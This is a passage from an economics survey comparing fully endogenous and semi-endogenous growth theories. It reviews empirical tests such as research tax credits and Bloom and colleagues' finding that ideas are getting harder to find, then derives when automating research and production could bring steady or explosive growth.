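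In the United States, 1 percent more researchers was associated with 0.374 percent higher productivity in the long run, with a standard error of 0.012. The 0.374 figure is an estimate of λ/β, and it implies that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises productivity by 30 percent. For the other 19 countries the estimate was 0.168, which implies a gain of 12 percent. This estimate may be smaller partly because Herzer subtracted the cross-country average from each year's figures, which removes the growth that all countries share, including growth from ideas that spread across borders.

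The American elasticity of 0.374 corresponds to a β/λ of 2.67, almost the same as the 2.69 that Ha and Howitt estimated for American researchers. They discarded their estimate because their test did not find a stable long-run relation between the two series. The match may be partly luck, since the years and data differ, but it suggests that the two sides disagree more about statistical significance than about the size of the relation.

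Herzer also estimated λ and β separately, at 0.129 and 0.344 for the United States and 0.012 and 0.070 for the other countries. These estimates are much less reliable than their ratio. The idea production function is an equation for the logarithm of the growth rate, but Herzer's regression, like several earlier ones, has the growth rate itself as its dependent variable. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, the regression's coefficients must be divided by about 0.01 to recover λ and β. This would make β about 34 for the United States, which is implausible. The coefficient more likely measures how quickly productivity recovers after a recession.

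The evidence here against fully endogenous theory is stronger than the evidence for semi-endogenous theory. However the rise in the research share is classified, it lasted more than three decades without a matching rise in productivity growth. The evidence that productivity follows the number of researchers is weaker because Herzer's tests allow for a constant but not for a steady trend. Two unrelated series that both rise along nearly straight lines can pass such a test, and the sample has only 34 observations.

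### Do research tax credits raise growth for good?

The theories also disagree about whether a lasting research subsidy raises growth permanently or only temporarily, which economists can test without measuring ideas. Minniti and Venturini (2016), in *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Policy*, tested this on 20 American manufacturing industries from 1975 to 2000. Firms can deduct part of their research spending from their taxes, at rates that differ between states. Minniti and Venturini used the locations of each industry's patent holders to calculate how much a dollar of research cost that industry after tax, then related this cost to growth in output per worker.

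Minniti and Venturini found that cheaper research went with faster growth. They estimate that raising the combined federal and state research tax credit from about 22.5 to 32.5 percent would increase average productivity growth from 5.3 to 5.7 percent a year. The 5.3 percent average is far above the median of 2.9 percent because a few extreme figures raise it. The effect held in most of their checks, including when they controlled for other taxes, profit margins and workforce skills.

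Direct federal funding of firms' research had no lasting effect. Most of it went to defence and aerospace, and Minniti and Venturini suggest it may have displaced private research. They also note that basic research may take decades to produce benefits, which would then fall outside their data.

Minniti and Venturini interpret the results as support for fully endogenous theory, and add that employment growth, their proxy for population growth, had no significant effect. The employment result is weak evidence against semi-endogenous theory, which links an industry's productivity to the growth of research, including research done elsewhere. Employment growth within the industry is a poor measure of that research growth.

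The larger problem is the short span of the data. Minniti and Venturini describe the effect as "persistent, if not permanent" and concede that 25 years may be too short to tell which. Research tax credits spread through the United States only from the early 1980s, so the data cover most of them for less than two decades. By Jones's calculations, a temporary growth spurt can take decades to fade. It fades sooner in faster-growing industries, but where β is small it could easily outlast the data.

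Herzer objects that the research share in these industries was not stationary, so its link with productivity growth may be spurious if productivity growth was stationary. The results of Minniti and Venturini's own tests for this depend on the number of lags. The p-value for the null hypothesis of a unit root in productivity growth is 0.009 with two lags, which suggests a stationary series, but 0.511 with three and 0.962 with four. They therefore treated both series as non-stationary and found that they were cointegrated. If that is right, the regression is valid, though Herzer calls the finding surprising. Minniti and Venturini's study is good evidence that tax credits raise productivity over a decade or two, which both theories predict.

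### Economies with both engines

The two mechanisms do not exclude each other. Research could get harder as productivity rises while part of growth still depends on the share of people in research. Cozzi (2017), in *Endogenous growth, semi-endogenous growth... or both?*, added the two together and found that, whatever weight each receives, only one of them determines growth in the long run. Cozzi (2021), in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, extended the argument to a general function:

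g_A = F(A^(−β) (sL)^λ, s^μ)

The first term is the semi-endogenous engine, in which s is the share of people in research and L is the population. The second is the fully endogenous engine, which depends only on s and has its own exponent, μ. F rises with both terms.

Long-run growth depends on whether the semi-endogenous engine is what Cozzi calls essential, meaning that growth would stop without it. If it is essential, long-run growth is λn/β, where n is population growth, as in Jones's model. The fully endogenous term is constant when s is constant, so growth can be steady only if the semi-endogenous term is constant too, which requires A^β to grow as fast as L^λ. The fully endogenous engine can still affect growth for a long time before growth settles at that rate.

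If the semi-endogenous engine is not essential, the result depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose the fully endogenous engine alone would produce growth of 1 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. The semi-endogenous engine can match that only if the population grows by 3 percent a year. If the population grows more slowly, research grows too slowly to offset the effect of rising productivity, so the semi-endogenous term shrinks toward zero and growth settles at 1 percent. If it grows faster, growth settles at λn/β. With population growth of 1 percent, the economy would grow by 1 percent a year, rather than the third of a percent it would reach if the semi-endogenous engine were essential. With a shrinking population, it would still grow by 1 percent rather than stop growing.

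The threshold rises with the share of people in research, so a research subsidy could move an economy from semi-endogenous to fully endogenous growth. *Combining semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth* (Cozzi, 2017) showed that this switch is possible if the two engines are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1). If σ is 1 or less, both engines are essential and the semi-endogenous rate prevails.

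Cozzi proposes a way to find out which case applies. If, for any given stock of ideas, fewer researchers always produce fewer new ideas, then the semi-endogenous engine is essential. An economy that runs on the fully endogenous engine alone breaks this rule, because if its population halved while the share of people in research stayed the same, the flow of new ideas would not change. Though most people would find the rule plausible, it assumes much of what is in dispute, since fully endogenous theory holds that a smaller economy has fewer product lines and so needs fewer researchers.

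In all of Cozzi's combinations of the two mechanisms, the data would show ideas getting harder to find, even where growth eventually becomes fully endogenous. Evidence that research is getting harder therefore rules out an economy with only the fully endogenous mechanism, but not one in which that mechanism eventually dominates.

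## Tests inside single products

National tests depend on a number that nobody observes, the number of product lines, Q. While Q stays uncertain, a defender of fully endogenous theory can explain any rise in national research by saying that it spread over more products. Looking at one product removes this escape route. Researchers who breed better corn all work on corn, so the idea production function for corn does not contain Q:

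g_A = d X^λ A^(−β), where A is the yield of an acre of corn and X is research on corn

If β is 0 inside every product, as fully endogenous theory assumes, a team of corn researchers of constant size raises yields by a constant percentage each year, and a growing team raises them by a growing percentage. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this prediction for computer chips, four crops, medicine and several hundred firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). Much of the later debate starts from this paper.

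### Counting effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of A by the number of researchers and call the result research productivity. When λ = 1, this equals d A^(−β), which stays constant if β is 0 and falls as A rises if β is positive.

Companies and governments usually report research spending rather than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide the spending by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of these graduates the money could have hired. A company that spends $10 million when they earn $10,000 a year has 1,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $100 million when they earn $50,000, it has 2,000.

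Dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages would bias the test against fully endogenous theory. In some versions of that theory, spending a constant share of GDP on research keeps growth steady permanently. GDP rises with productivity, so research spending adjusted only for inflation rises too, and growth per real dollar falls even though ideas have not become harder to find. Dividing by wages, which also rise with productivity, cancels this effect, much as Ha and Howitt did by dividing spending by A.

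Bloom and colleagues needed cases with good, long records of both progress and research. They also looked at aircraft speed, solar panels, lighting and genome sequencing, but could not measure the research behind them. The cases they kept are mostly long-established technologies.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year. This rate held from the early 1970s into the 2010s. To measure the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the spending of Intel, Texas Instruments and some 30 other firms, using each firm's patents to estimate how much went to semiconductors. Effective research rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting value.

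For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured progress as growth in average yield per acre on American farms. They used a narrow measure of research, which counts only work on better seeds, and a broad one that adds work on pesticides and herbicides. For the national figures, they compared growth in total factor productivity with investment in research, software and other intellectual property.

| Case | Period | Rise in effective research | Change in research productivity per year | β |
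|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
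| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 14.8-fold | −3.5% | none |
| Listed firms, by sales | 1980s–2010s | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case. The exception is cotton when crop protection research is included, which shows how much an estimate for a single crop can depend on which research one counts.

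The drug figures compare industry research spending with the number of new molecular entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient, that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Approvals roughly tripled while effective research rose almost 15-fold. The count gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough. For a more direct measure of medical benefit, Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. Spending figures by disease do not exist, so they measured research input by the number of scientific publications on each disease, counting either all publications or only those reporting clinical trials. Years saved per clinical-trial publication fell 4.8-fold for all cancers and 22.6-fold for breast cancer between 1975 and 2006, and 25.3-fold for heart disease between 1968 and 2011. But years saved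 per publication of any kind fell only 1.2-fold for all cancers, so the size of the decline for cancer as a whole depends almost entirely on the choice of input. Cancer research also became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s before its productivity fell.

These medical cases have no β because β is defined for percentage growth, and life expectancy in rich countries rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade rather than a constant percentage.

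Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues turned to Compustat, a database of publicly traded American companies. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research productivity, measured by sales growth per effective researcher, fell 9.2-fold on average. It was roughly constant, changing by less than 1 percent a year, in only 4.3 percent of them. Sales are a poor measure of ideas because a young company's sales can grow fast from a small base and then slow down, regardless of its research. A check on American manufacturers in census data gave smaller declines. Bui (2025), in slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reports a fall of 7.8 percent a year in those data, and of 6.0 percent when the input is the actual number of scientists.

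### From growth rates to research difficulty

The values of β in the table come from a single division. With λ = 1, research productivity is d A^(−β), so when A grows by 1 percent, research productivity falls by β percent. Therefore

β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth of A)

For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy it is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4. The 1.5 percent productivity growth rate is rounded, and a rate of 1.65 percent would give 3.1, so Jones uses 3. National tests gave similar values for β/λ: 2.7 in Herzer's estimate for the United States and 3.4 from the averages in Ha and Howitt's data.

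Research productivity falls faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β is much smaller for chips because they also improve much faster. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. For the whole economy, where β is 3.4, each doubling of productivity would take more than ten times as many researchers as the last to happen as quickly. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity has fallen so quickly in chips because demand for computing made it worthwhile to keep adding researchers.

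A smaller λ would shrink these estimates almost in proportion. At λ = 0.75, the estimate for chips is 0.15. The choice of λ does not affect how fast research has to grow to keep progress steady. At the national rate of decline in research productivity, research has to double about every 13 years.

These results are evidence against the theory with product dilution in two ways. The theory implies that new products absorb the extra researchers, so research on corn or chips should not have grown 20-fold. It also implies that when research on a product does grow, progress should accelerate, which did not happen. One could still argue that "corn" is too broad a category, and that breeders now develop many more varieties for different soils and climates, each with a team of constant size. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but if a product can always be divided further, no evidence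 could count against the theory.

### Abandoning products that have become hard to improve

A more serious reply is that growth could come from moving to new products. Film cameras got better for decades until engineers ran short of ways to improve them, and then digital cameras offered new things to improve, such as sensors and software. A study that follows one product will record the slowdown in its improvement but miss the gains from the product that replaces it.

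Bloom and colleagues considered an extreme form of this idea, Romer's original model, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. Research productivity for the whole economy should then be constant, but it fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. They allowed that inventing new products might not have become harder, if all the growth in research went into improving existing products while a constant number of inventors created new ones at an undiminished rate. They thought this unlikely, because a growing population would presumably supply more inventors too.

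*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that does not need the loophole. New firms invent products, and existing firms improve them. At a random time, a product reaches a point where it cannot be improved further. Its quality then stays the same while the average rises, and the firm closes when its product's quality falls to 87 percent of the average. New products also enter at 87 percent of the average, but they can still be improved. As in Howitt's model, the number of products grows in proportion to the population (ψ = 1).

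Growth in consumption per person has two parts:

g = n/(σ − 1) + (growth of average quality)

Here n is population growth and σ is the elasticity of substitution between products. The first part arises because people value variety. With n = 1 percent and σ = 4, it adds 0.33 points. Aghion and colleagues set the remaining values so that the model matches 2 percent growth and American data on the size and closure of business establishments, which leaves 1.67 points for quality. If population growth stopped, the 0.33 points would vanish, but quality growth would rise to 1.78 percent because fewer new products would be pulling down average quality. Total growth would therefore fall only from 2 to 1.78 percent, whereas in Jones's model it would fall to zero.

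The model also produces the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found, because improving a product that is already better than average takes more labour. With the calibrated values, a product that can still improve gets 4.4 percent better each year but needs about 8 percent more development labour every year. Research productivity measured inside that product would fall by about 8 percent a year, while the whole economy kept growing steadily at a rate that policy can change. The within-product evidence therefore rejects β = 0 inside each product but does not rule out fully endogenous growth overall.

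The result depends on new products starting out close to the current average quality. If they always started at the same quality, each closure would throw away the accumulated improvements. Long-run growth would then come only from population growth, and the model would become semi-endogenous. In effect, the model replaces the exact condition that older theories placed on β with a condition on what new products inherit. Aghion and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that later generations of American factories start out more productive than earlier ones, though this does not show that the inheritance is fully proportional.

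Aghion and colleagues describe their calibration as an illustration. It treats each shop, office or factory as a product and implies that a product can be improved for only about four years on average, but chips and corn, the best-measured cases, improved for four decades. Replacement alone also does not explain why the share of Americans in research could rise for decades without faster growth. If the number of products only kept pace with the population, research per product rose, and quality should have improved faster.

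Policy has a narrower effect on long-run growth than in older fully endogenous models. A 10 percent subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, but a 10 percent subsidy for inventing new ones lowers it by 0.43 percentage points, because each firm gains less from improving its product when it has more competitors. Subsidizing both at the same rate leaves long-run growth unchanged, as in Jones's model.

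The economist Philip Trammell thinks that Bloom and colleagues did not settle the debate, for the reason Aghion and colleagues give. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (2025), he nevertheless guesses that rising difficulty explains most of the long fall in progress per researcher. He has also found a separate problem with theories of this family, which imply that economies waste enormous effort on variety.

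### What counts as progress, and what counts as research

Other critics question how ideas are measured. An essay in an OECD book gives the example of corn between 1980 and 2008, when American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields went from about 100 bushels to about 150, their growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent a year. Ideas got harder to find if an idea is a given percentage gain in yield, but not if it is a given number of extra bushels.

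Bloom and colleagues concede that the percentage definition is a convention, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Percentages are still the right unit for choosing between the growth theories, because the theories disagree about what sustains a constant percentage growth rate. If a team of constant size adds a constant number of bushels each year, then β = 1, which is semi-endogenous.

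The same example has a larger uncertainty, which is what research to count as the input. β for corn is about 1 with all agricultural research and 7.2 with research on corn seed alone. Bloom and colleagues chose yield per acre because breeding affects it directly, whereas output per farmer also depends on tractors. But a seed company's results also draw on work in genetics and chemistry that no corn budget includes. They answer that research productivity is a residual, which includes the effect of everything they did not measure. Missing inputs would exaggerate the decline in research productivity only if they grew more slowly than the measured ones. General agricultural research may have grown more slowly, so the exact β for a single crop deserves little trust.

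The direction of the result is much harder to overturn. Research on corn seed grew 23-fold, so if yields grew by 2 percent a year at the start, constant research productivity would require growth of 46 percent a year at the end. A constant error in measuring progress cannot explain a gap that large. Research productivity in chips also fell under several definitions. It fell 26-fold with a broad definition of semiconductor research, and 5-fold in the most favourable variant, which uses the industry's productivity growth instead of transistor density.

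Comparing β across industries is less safe. Transistor density is a physical quantity, and its value to users may grow more slowly than density itself. If value grew only half as fast, the same research record would give β = 0.4 instead of 0.2. The gap between chips and the economy would still be large, but part of the measured gap would come from the unit of measurement.

Wages are also an imperfect guide to what a research budget buys, because laboratories spend part of their money on instruments and computers, and computers have become far cheaper relative to wages. A budget that shifted towards computing bought more research inputs than the wage-based measure shows, so research productivity fell by more than the table shows.

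### Re-estimates with patents

Bloom and colleagues compare research directly with growth and attribute the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that the decline could have other causes. For example, new regulation or weaker competition might prevent ideas from raising output, and the estimated β would still be higher. The paper therefore uses patents to measure ideas and examines two steps separately, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth.

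Fort and colleagues link patents to all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among Compustat firms, but those firms' share of patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent. Patents that later inventors cited, and breakthrough patents, rose relative to research spending both among all firms and among Compustat firms. Fort and colleagues also estimated that doubling a firm's research spending went with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the mid-2010s.

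Firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relation did not weaken either. The growth that all firms shared regardless of their patents did decline, especially after 2002.

Patents have the weaknesses that Herzer's review exposed, since firms may file more of them for the same amount of progress. Fort and colleagues answer that if each patent had come to represent less progress, the link between patents and growth should have weakened. But they measure that link by comparing firms in the same period, so they would miss a decline in how much every patent contributes to the productivity of other firms. Such a decline would appear as slower growth for all firms. Fort and colleagues mention this decline in spillovers as a possible cause of the slowdown. For the economy as a whole, it would be a fall in research productivity like the one Bloom and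 colleagues report.

Fort and colleagues' own data show research spending rising threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. A theory in which more research per product permanently raises growth has to explain that gap, whether it arises between research and patents or between patents and output. But their findings do undermine treating β = 3.4 as a fixed property of research. If regulation or competition caused part of the decline in research productivity, the true β is lower.

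The people who do research may also have changed. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who found that average research productivity falls as the share of workers in research grows, because the new researchers differ in ability from the existing ones. The fall ends once the share stops rising. Dividing research spending by wages corrects for this only to the extent that pay reflects research ability, so some of the measured decline in research productivity may be temporary.

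## Growth when machines supply the research

Existing estimates of β come from research done mainly by people, and an economy cannot manufacture people from its output. If machines do part of the research, higher productivity raises output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find ideas that raise productivity again. Whether this loop can replace population growth as the source of long-run growth depends on how much harder research gets as productivity rises, how many research tasks machines can do, and how much the rest of the economy still relies on people.

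### From output to research and back

The derivation needs an equation for ordinary production alongside the one for ideas. Economists commonly write output, Y, as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is the number of people. The exponent 1 − α equals the share of income that goes to workers, about 0.6 in the example below.

Research also consists of tasks, such as running experiments, analysing data and searching for materials. Suppose machines do a fraction f_A of them and people do the rest. Following an approach that the economist Joseph Zeira applied to production in 1998, research input is

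X = K^(f_A) L^(1−f_A)

apart from a constant, if fixed shares of all machines and all people work in research. At f_A = 0.5, doubling the machines alone raises research input by 41 percent. At f_A = 0, the equation gives X = L, the human research of Jones's model. Multiplying the inputs in this way assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research tasks is exactly 1, so enough machines can make up for any shortage of people. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually hold research back.

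Let the population grow at the rate n, let λ be 1, and let product dilution, ψ, be 0. An economy that invests a constant share of its output ends up with capital growing as fast as output. Output growth is

g_Y = g_A + α g_K + (1 − α) n

and setting g_K equal to g_Y gives

g_Y = g_A/(1 − α) + n

At a labour share of 0.6, productivity growth of 1 percent therefore brings growth of 1.67 percent in output per person, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. Research input grows at f_A times the growth rate of capital plus 1 − f_A times that of the population:

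g_X = f_A g_K + (1 − f_A) n = n + f_A g_A/(1 − α)

Steady growth requires research input to grow just fast enough to offset rising difficulty, so g_X = β g_A. Substituting for g_X and solving for g_A gives

g_A = n / (β − f_A/(1 − α))

Without machines this is n/β, as in Jones's model. The term f_A/(1 − α) measures the feedback. When productivity rises by 1 percent, capital per person eventually rises by 1/(1 − α) percent, and research input rises by f_A times that.

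### A borderline between slow and explosive growth

The formula holds only while its denominator is positive. To see what happens otherwise, put the machines back into the idea production function. Capital per person rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), so research input rises in proportion to L A^(f_A/(1−α)), and

g_A = c L A^(−D), with D = β − f_A/(1 − α)

The constant c depends on how much the economy invests and how much of its capital and labour it puts into research. Each new idea is as hard to find as before, but it also provides part of the resources for finding the next one. The economy therefore behaves as if research difficulty had fallen from β to D.

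When D is above zero, growth remains semi-endogenous. It is faster than with human researchers alone, but it still fades out if the population stops growing.

With D equal to zero, productivity drops out of the growth equation and g_A = cL. An economy with a constant population then grows forever at a steady rate that depends on its investment and research shares. This is fully endogenous growth, and it does not require β to be zero. If the population grows, growth accelerates, as in Romer's model.

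When D is below zero, every rise in productivity speeds up growth. If the population is constant, capital keeps pace with output, and productivity initially grows at the rate g_0, the equation gives infinite productivity after 1/(−D g_0) years. For D = −0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, that is 100 years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop describing the economy before then.

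Steady fully endogenous growth thus occurs only when f_A equals β(1 − α). An economy that kept automating its research would pass through this value on the way to explosive growth, and would remain at it only if automation stopped exactly there.

### The whole economy at β = 3.1

The national estimates of β in the previous sections lie between about 2.7 and 3.4. The table uses 3.1, a labour share of 0.6 and population growth of 1 percent a year. Its second column, f_Y, is the fraction of the production tasks now done by people that machines take over. This automation lowers the exponent on labour in production from 1 − α to (1 − α)(1 − f_Y), so that

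D = β − f_A / ((1 − α)(1 − f_Y))

| Research automated (f_A) | Production automated (f_Y) | D | Long-run growth of A | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.10 | 0.32% | 0.54% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.44% | 0.74% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.70% | 1.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.10 | 0.32% | 1.08% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.14% | 2.53% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.10% | 8.62% |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.23 | explosive | explosive |

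Automating all research tasks, with production unchanged, slightly more than doubles long-run growth, from 0.32n to 0.70n. A 1 percent rise in productivity leads to enough extra research to raise productivity by another 0.54 percent, which leads to a further 0.29 percent, and so on. Including the first 1 percent, these rounds add up to 2.16 percent, so growth is 2.16 times as fast. Growth would become explosive only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Since f_A cannot exceed 1, β would have to be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for this to happen.

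Automating production makes the rounds larger, because output then relies less on labour and more on capital, which the economy can build. With all research automated, D reaches zero at f_Y = 1 − 1/(0.6 × 3.1), or about 0.46. In Zeira's interpretation, where α is the share of production tasks already automated, machines would then do about 68 percent of production tasks, up from 40 percent. If machines did only half of the research tasks, they would have to take over 73 percent of people's production tasks for D to reach zero, instead of 46 percent.

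The result is moderately sensitive to β. With all research automated, the line lies at f_Y = 0.38 for β = 2.7 and at 0.51 for β = 3.4. The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that enough machines can make up for a shortage of people in production and in research.

### How quickly growth would respond

Growth can take a very long time to approach its long-run rate. In the equation g_A = c L A^(−D), g_A changes at a proportional rate of n − D g_A a year. With n at 1 percent and D positive, g_A can therefore never rise by more than 1 percent of its own value in a year. At f_A = 1 and f_Y = 0.4, productivity growth that started at 1 percent would take more than a century to get near 3.1 percent.

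Just past the line, the explosion also takes a long time. At f_Y = 0.5, starting from productivity growth of 1 percent, the equation gives infinite productivity after more than 160 years if the population grows by 1 percent a year, and after more than 400 years if it is constant. Further past the line, this happens much sooner, and growth is then limited by how quickly the economy can build machines.

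These calculations leave out the sudden increase in research input that automation could bring. Trammell and Korinek estimate its possible size from computing power in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of American GDP, so it could rise a long way before a shortage of workers to build chips limited it.

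Suppose automated researchers raised research input tenfold in a single year. With λ = 1, productivity growth would jump from 1 percent to 10 percent. With β = 3.1 and production unchanged, it would fall below 5 percent within a decade and keep falling towards 0.7 percent. Trammell and Korinek argue that such a surge might last, because some of the new ideas would be ways to automate production. In the table's terms, the surge would raise f_Y, and the economy could cross the line before growth faded.

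### Buying research with output, before AI

Growth theorists treated output as the input to research long before machines were expected to do the research. In the lab-equipment model that Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer presented in 1991, research uses labour, skills and machines in the same proportions as the production of goods. A given amount of output spent on research therefore yields the same number of new designs, however many already exist. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to spending divided by A, which means that β = 1.

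Output in that model is proportional to A for a given population, so if research spending is a constant share of output, it grows as fast as the stock of designs. The feedback is therefore 1, and D = 1 − 1 = 0. This puts the lab-equipment model on the borderline, which is why it produces steady growth with a constant population and accelerating growth with a rising one. With β = 3, growth in the same model would be semi-endogenous, even though output could buy all of the research.

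Trammell and Korinek point out that many fully endogenous models are also lab-equipment models, with capital as the only research input. These models avoid explosive growth because of firms' incentives. An innovator earns profits only until someone else finds something better, so the faster ideas arrive, the less time each one is profitable. If innovation kept speeding up, that time would eventually be too short to pay for the research, and firms would cut back. The formula for D leaves this out because it assumes that research receives a constant share of the economy's resources.

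### Partial automation can be enough

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models several forms of automation. If machines do all production but technology, A, still grows at a constant rate g, output is Y = AK, where K is capital. Output grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. This rate keeps rising as A rises, but it is finite at every date because automating production does not speed up the growth of A.

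If machines do all research and people still produce the goods, with Y = AL, productivity can become infinite in finite time, but only if β is below 1, because the feedback in this version is exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues cited evidence that innovation is getting harder, and a β of 3.1 rules out the explosion in this case.

Their most influential example assumes that machines do only some of the tasks in both production and research, and it uses the same multiplicative equations as above. Explosive growth then requires f_A to exceed β(1 − α), which makes D negative. With α, f_A and β all equal to 0.5, D is −0.5 and growth explodes even though people still do half the tasks in both production and research. With the national β of 3.1 and the same α and f_A, D is 2.1 and growth stays semi-endogenous. The example shows that explosive growth does not require full automation in principle, but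 its result depends on a β about a sixth as large as the national estimate.

The condition was right, but the last step of the published proof was wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, his proof appears in the 2023 version of his survey with Korinek. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a shorter proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote in December 2025 after Jones gave it the equations and asked for the condition.

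The difficulty is that capital does not really stay in proportion to output when growth accelerates. Machines take time to build, so capital lags behind. A proof has to show that this lag cannot stop the explosion. ChatGPT's proof replaces capital and ideas with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. Depreciation aside, the equations then become

rate of change of k ∝ a^(1/β)

rate of change of a ∝ k^(f_A/(1−α))

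Each variable now drives only the other. The product of the two exponents, f_A/(β(1 − α)), measures the strength of one full round of feedback, which was 0.54 in the worked example. If the product is above 1, the rate at which a increases eventually exceeds a raised to some power greater than 1, so a becomes infinite in finite time. If the product is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. Depreciation removes a constant percentage of capital each year, so it delays the explosion but doesn't change the threshold of 1.

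*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to economies with several research sectors that make one another more productive.

### What productivity multiplies

Trammell and Korinek get a smaller effect from automating research alone. In their semi-endogenous case, full automation raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2, a factor of 1.5 instead of the 2.16 above. They treat output as proportional to AL, so the feedback is 1 instead of 1/(1 − α), and they take a β of about 3 from Bloom and colleagues.

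The two choices do not fit together well, because productivity multiplies only labour in Y = AL, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured total factor productivity, which multiplies capital and labour together. Labour-multiplying productivity has to grow by 1.67 percent to raise output as much as 1 percent growth in total factor productivity. Measured in that unit, the same research history gives a β of about 1.9 instead of 3.1. With β at 1.9, the formula gives growth of 0.54n with human researchers and 1.16n with automated ones, matching the table's figures for output per person. The corrected effect is larger, but automating research alone still does not cause explosive growth.

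Trammell and Korinek also consider natural resources, which neither people nor machines can multiply. Suppose machines took over every production task that people now do, and resources accounted for 5 percent of output, slightly more than their current share. The exponent of 0.05 on resources would then replace the labour exponent in the formula, and D would be negative as soon as machines did more than 0.05 × 3.1, or about 16 percent, of research tasks. A fixed factor with so small a share hardly slows the loop. If resources are hard to replace, however, their share rises as everything else becomes abundant. Growth would then accelerate for a substantial period and eventually slow down, even with production and research fully automated.

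### Whether machines would change the exponents

All these calculations apply estimates from human research to machines, which may not have the same β or λ. The line depends on the ratio β/λ, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why that ratio could fall. Extra money for human research pays for more separate brains, which communicate slowly, while extra money for AI could also pay for larger, better-integrated systems, which could raise λ. Research might also be less difficult as knowledge accumulates for a system that can consider larger combinations of existing ideas at once, which would lower β.

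Ekerdt and Wu found that average research ability falls as more people enter research, and they estimate that without this effect λ/β would be about 3/5 (β = 1.67 at λ = 1). An economy that can copy its best automated researcher any number of times would avoid the effect. With a labour share of 0.6, that ratio puts fully automated research almost exactly on the borderline between semi-endogenous and explosive growth, even with no automation of production. A small error in the ratio or the labour share could therefore change which kind of growth follows.

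Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why research gets harder. The first is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, a burden that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape. The second is that the best ideas have already been found, which better researchers cannot change. Nobody has measured how much of the national β comes from each cause, so these arguments show which way β might move but not how far.

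Faster research by machines could even slow growth if people must finish each innovation. In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that take two steps, with machines doing the first and people the second. The faster the machines work, the sooner the next innovation displaces the current one, and the less firms earn from paying people for the second step. If innovations follow one another without delay, human research becomes unprofitable and growth tapers off. Because this limit comes from private incentives, public funding of the second step could in principle remove it.

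### AI as a stock of knowledge that nobody buys

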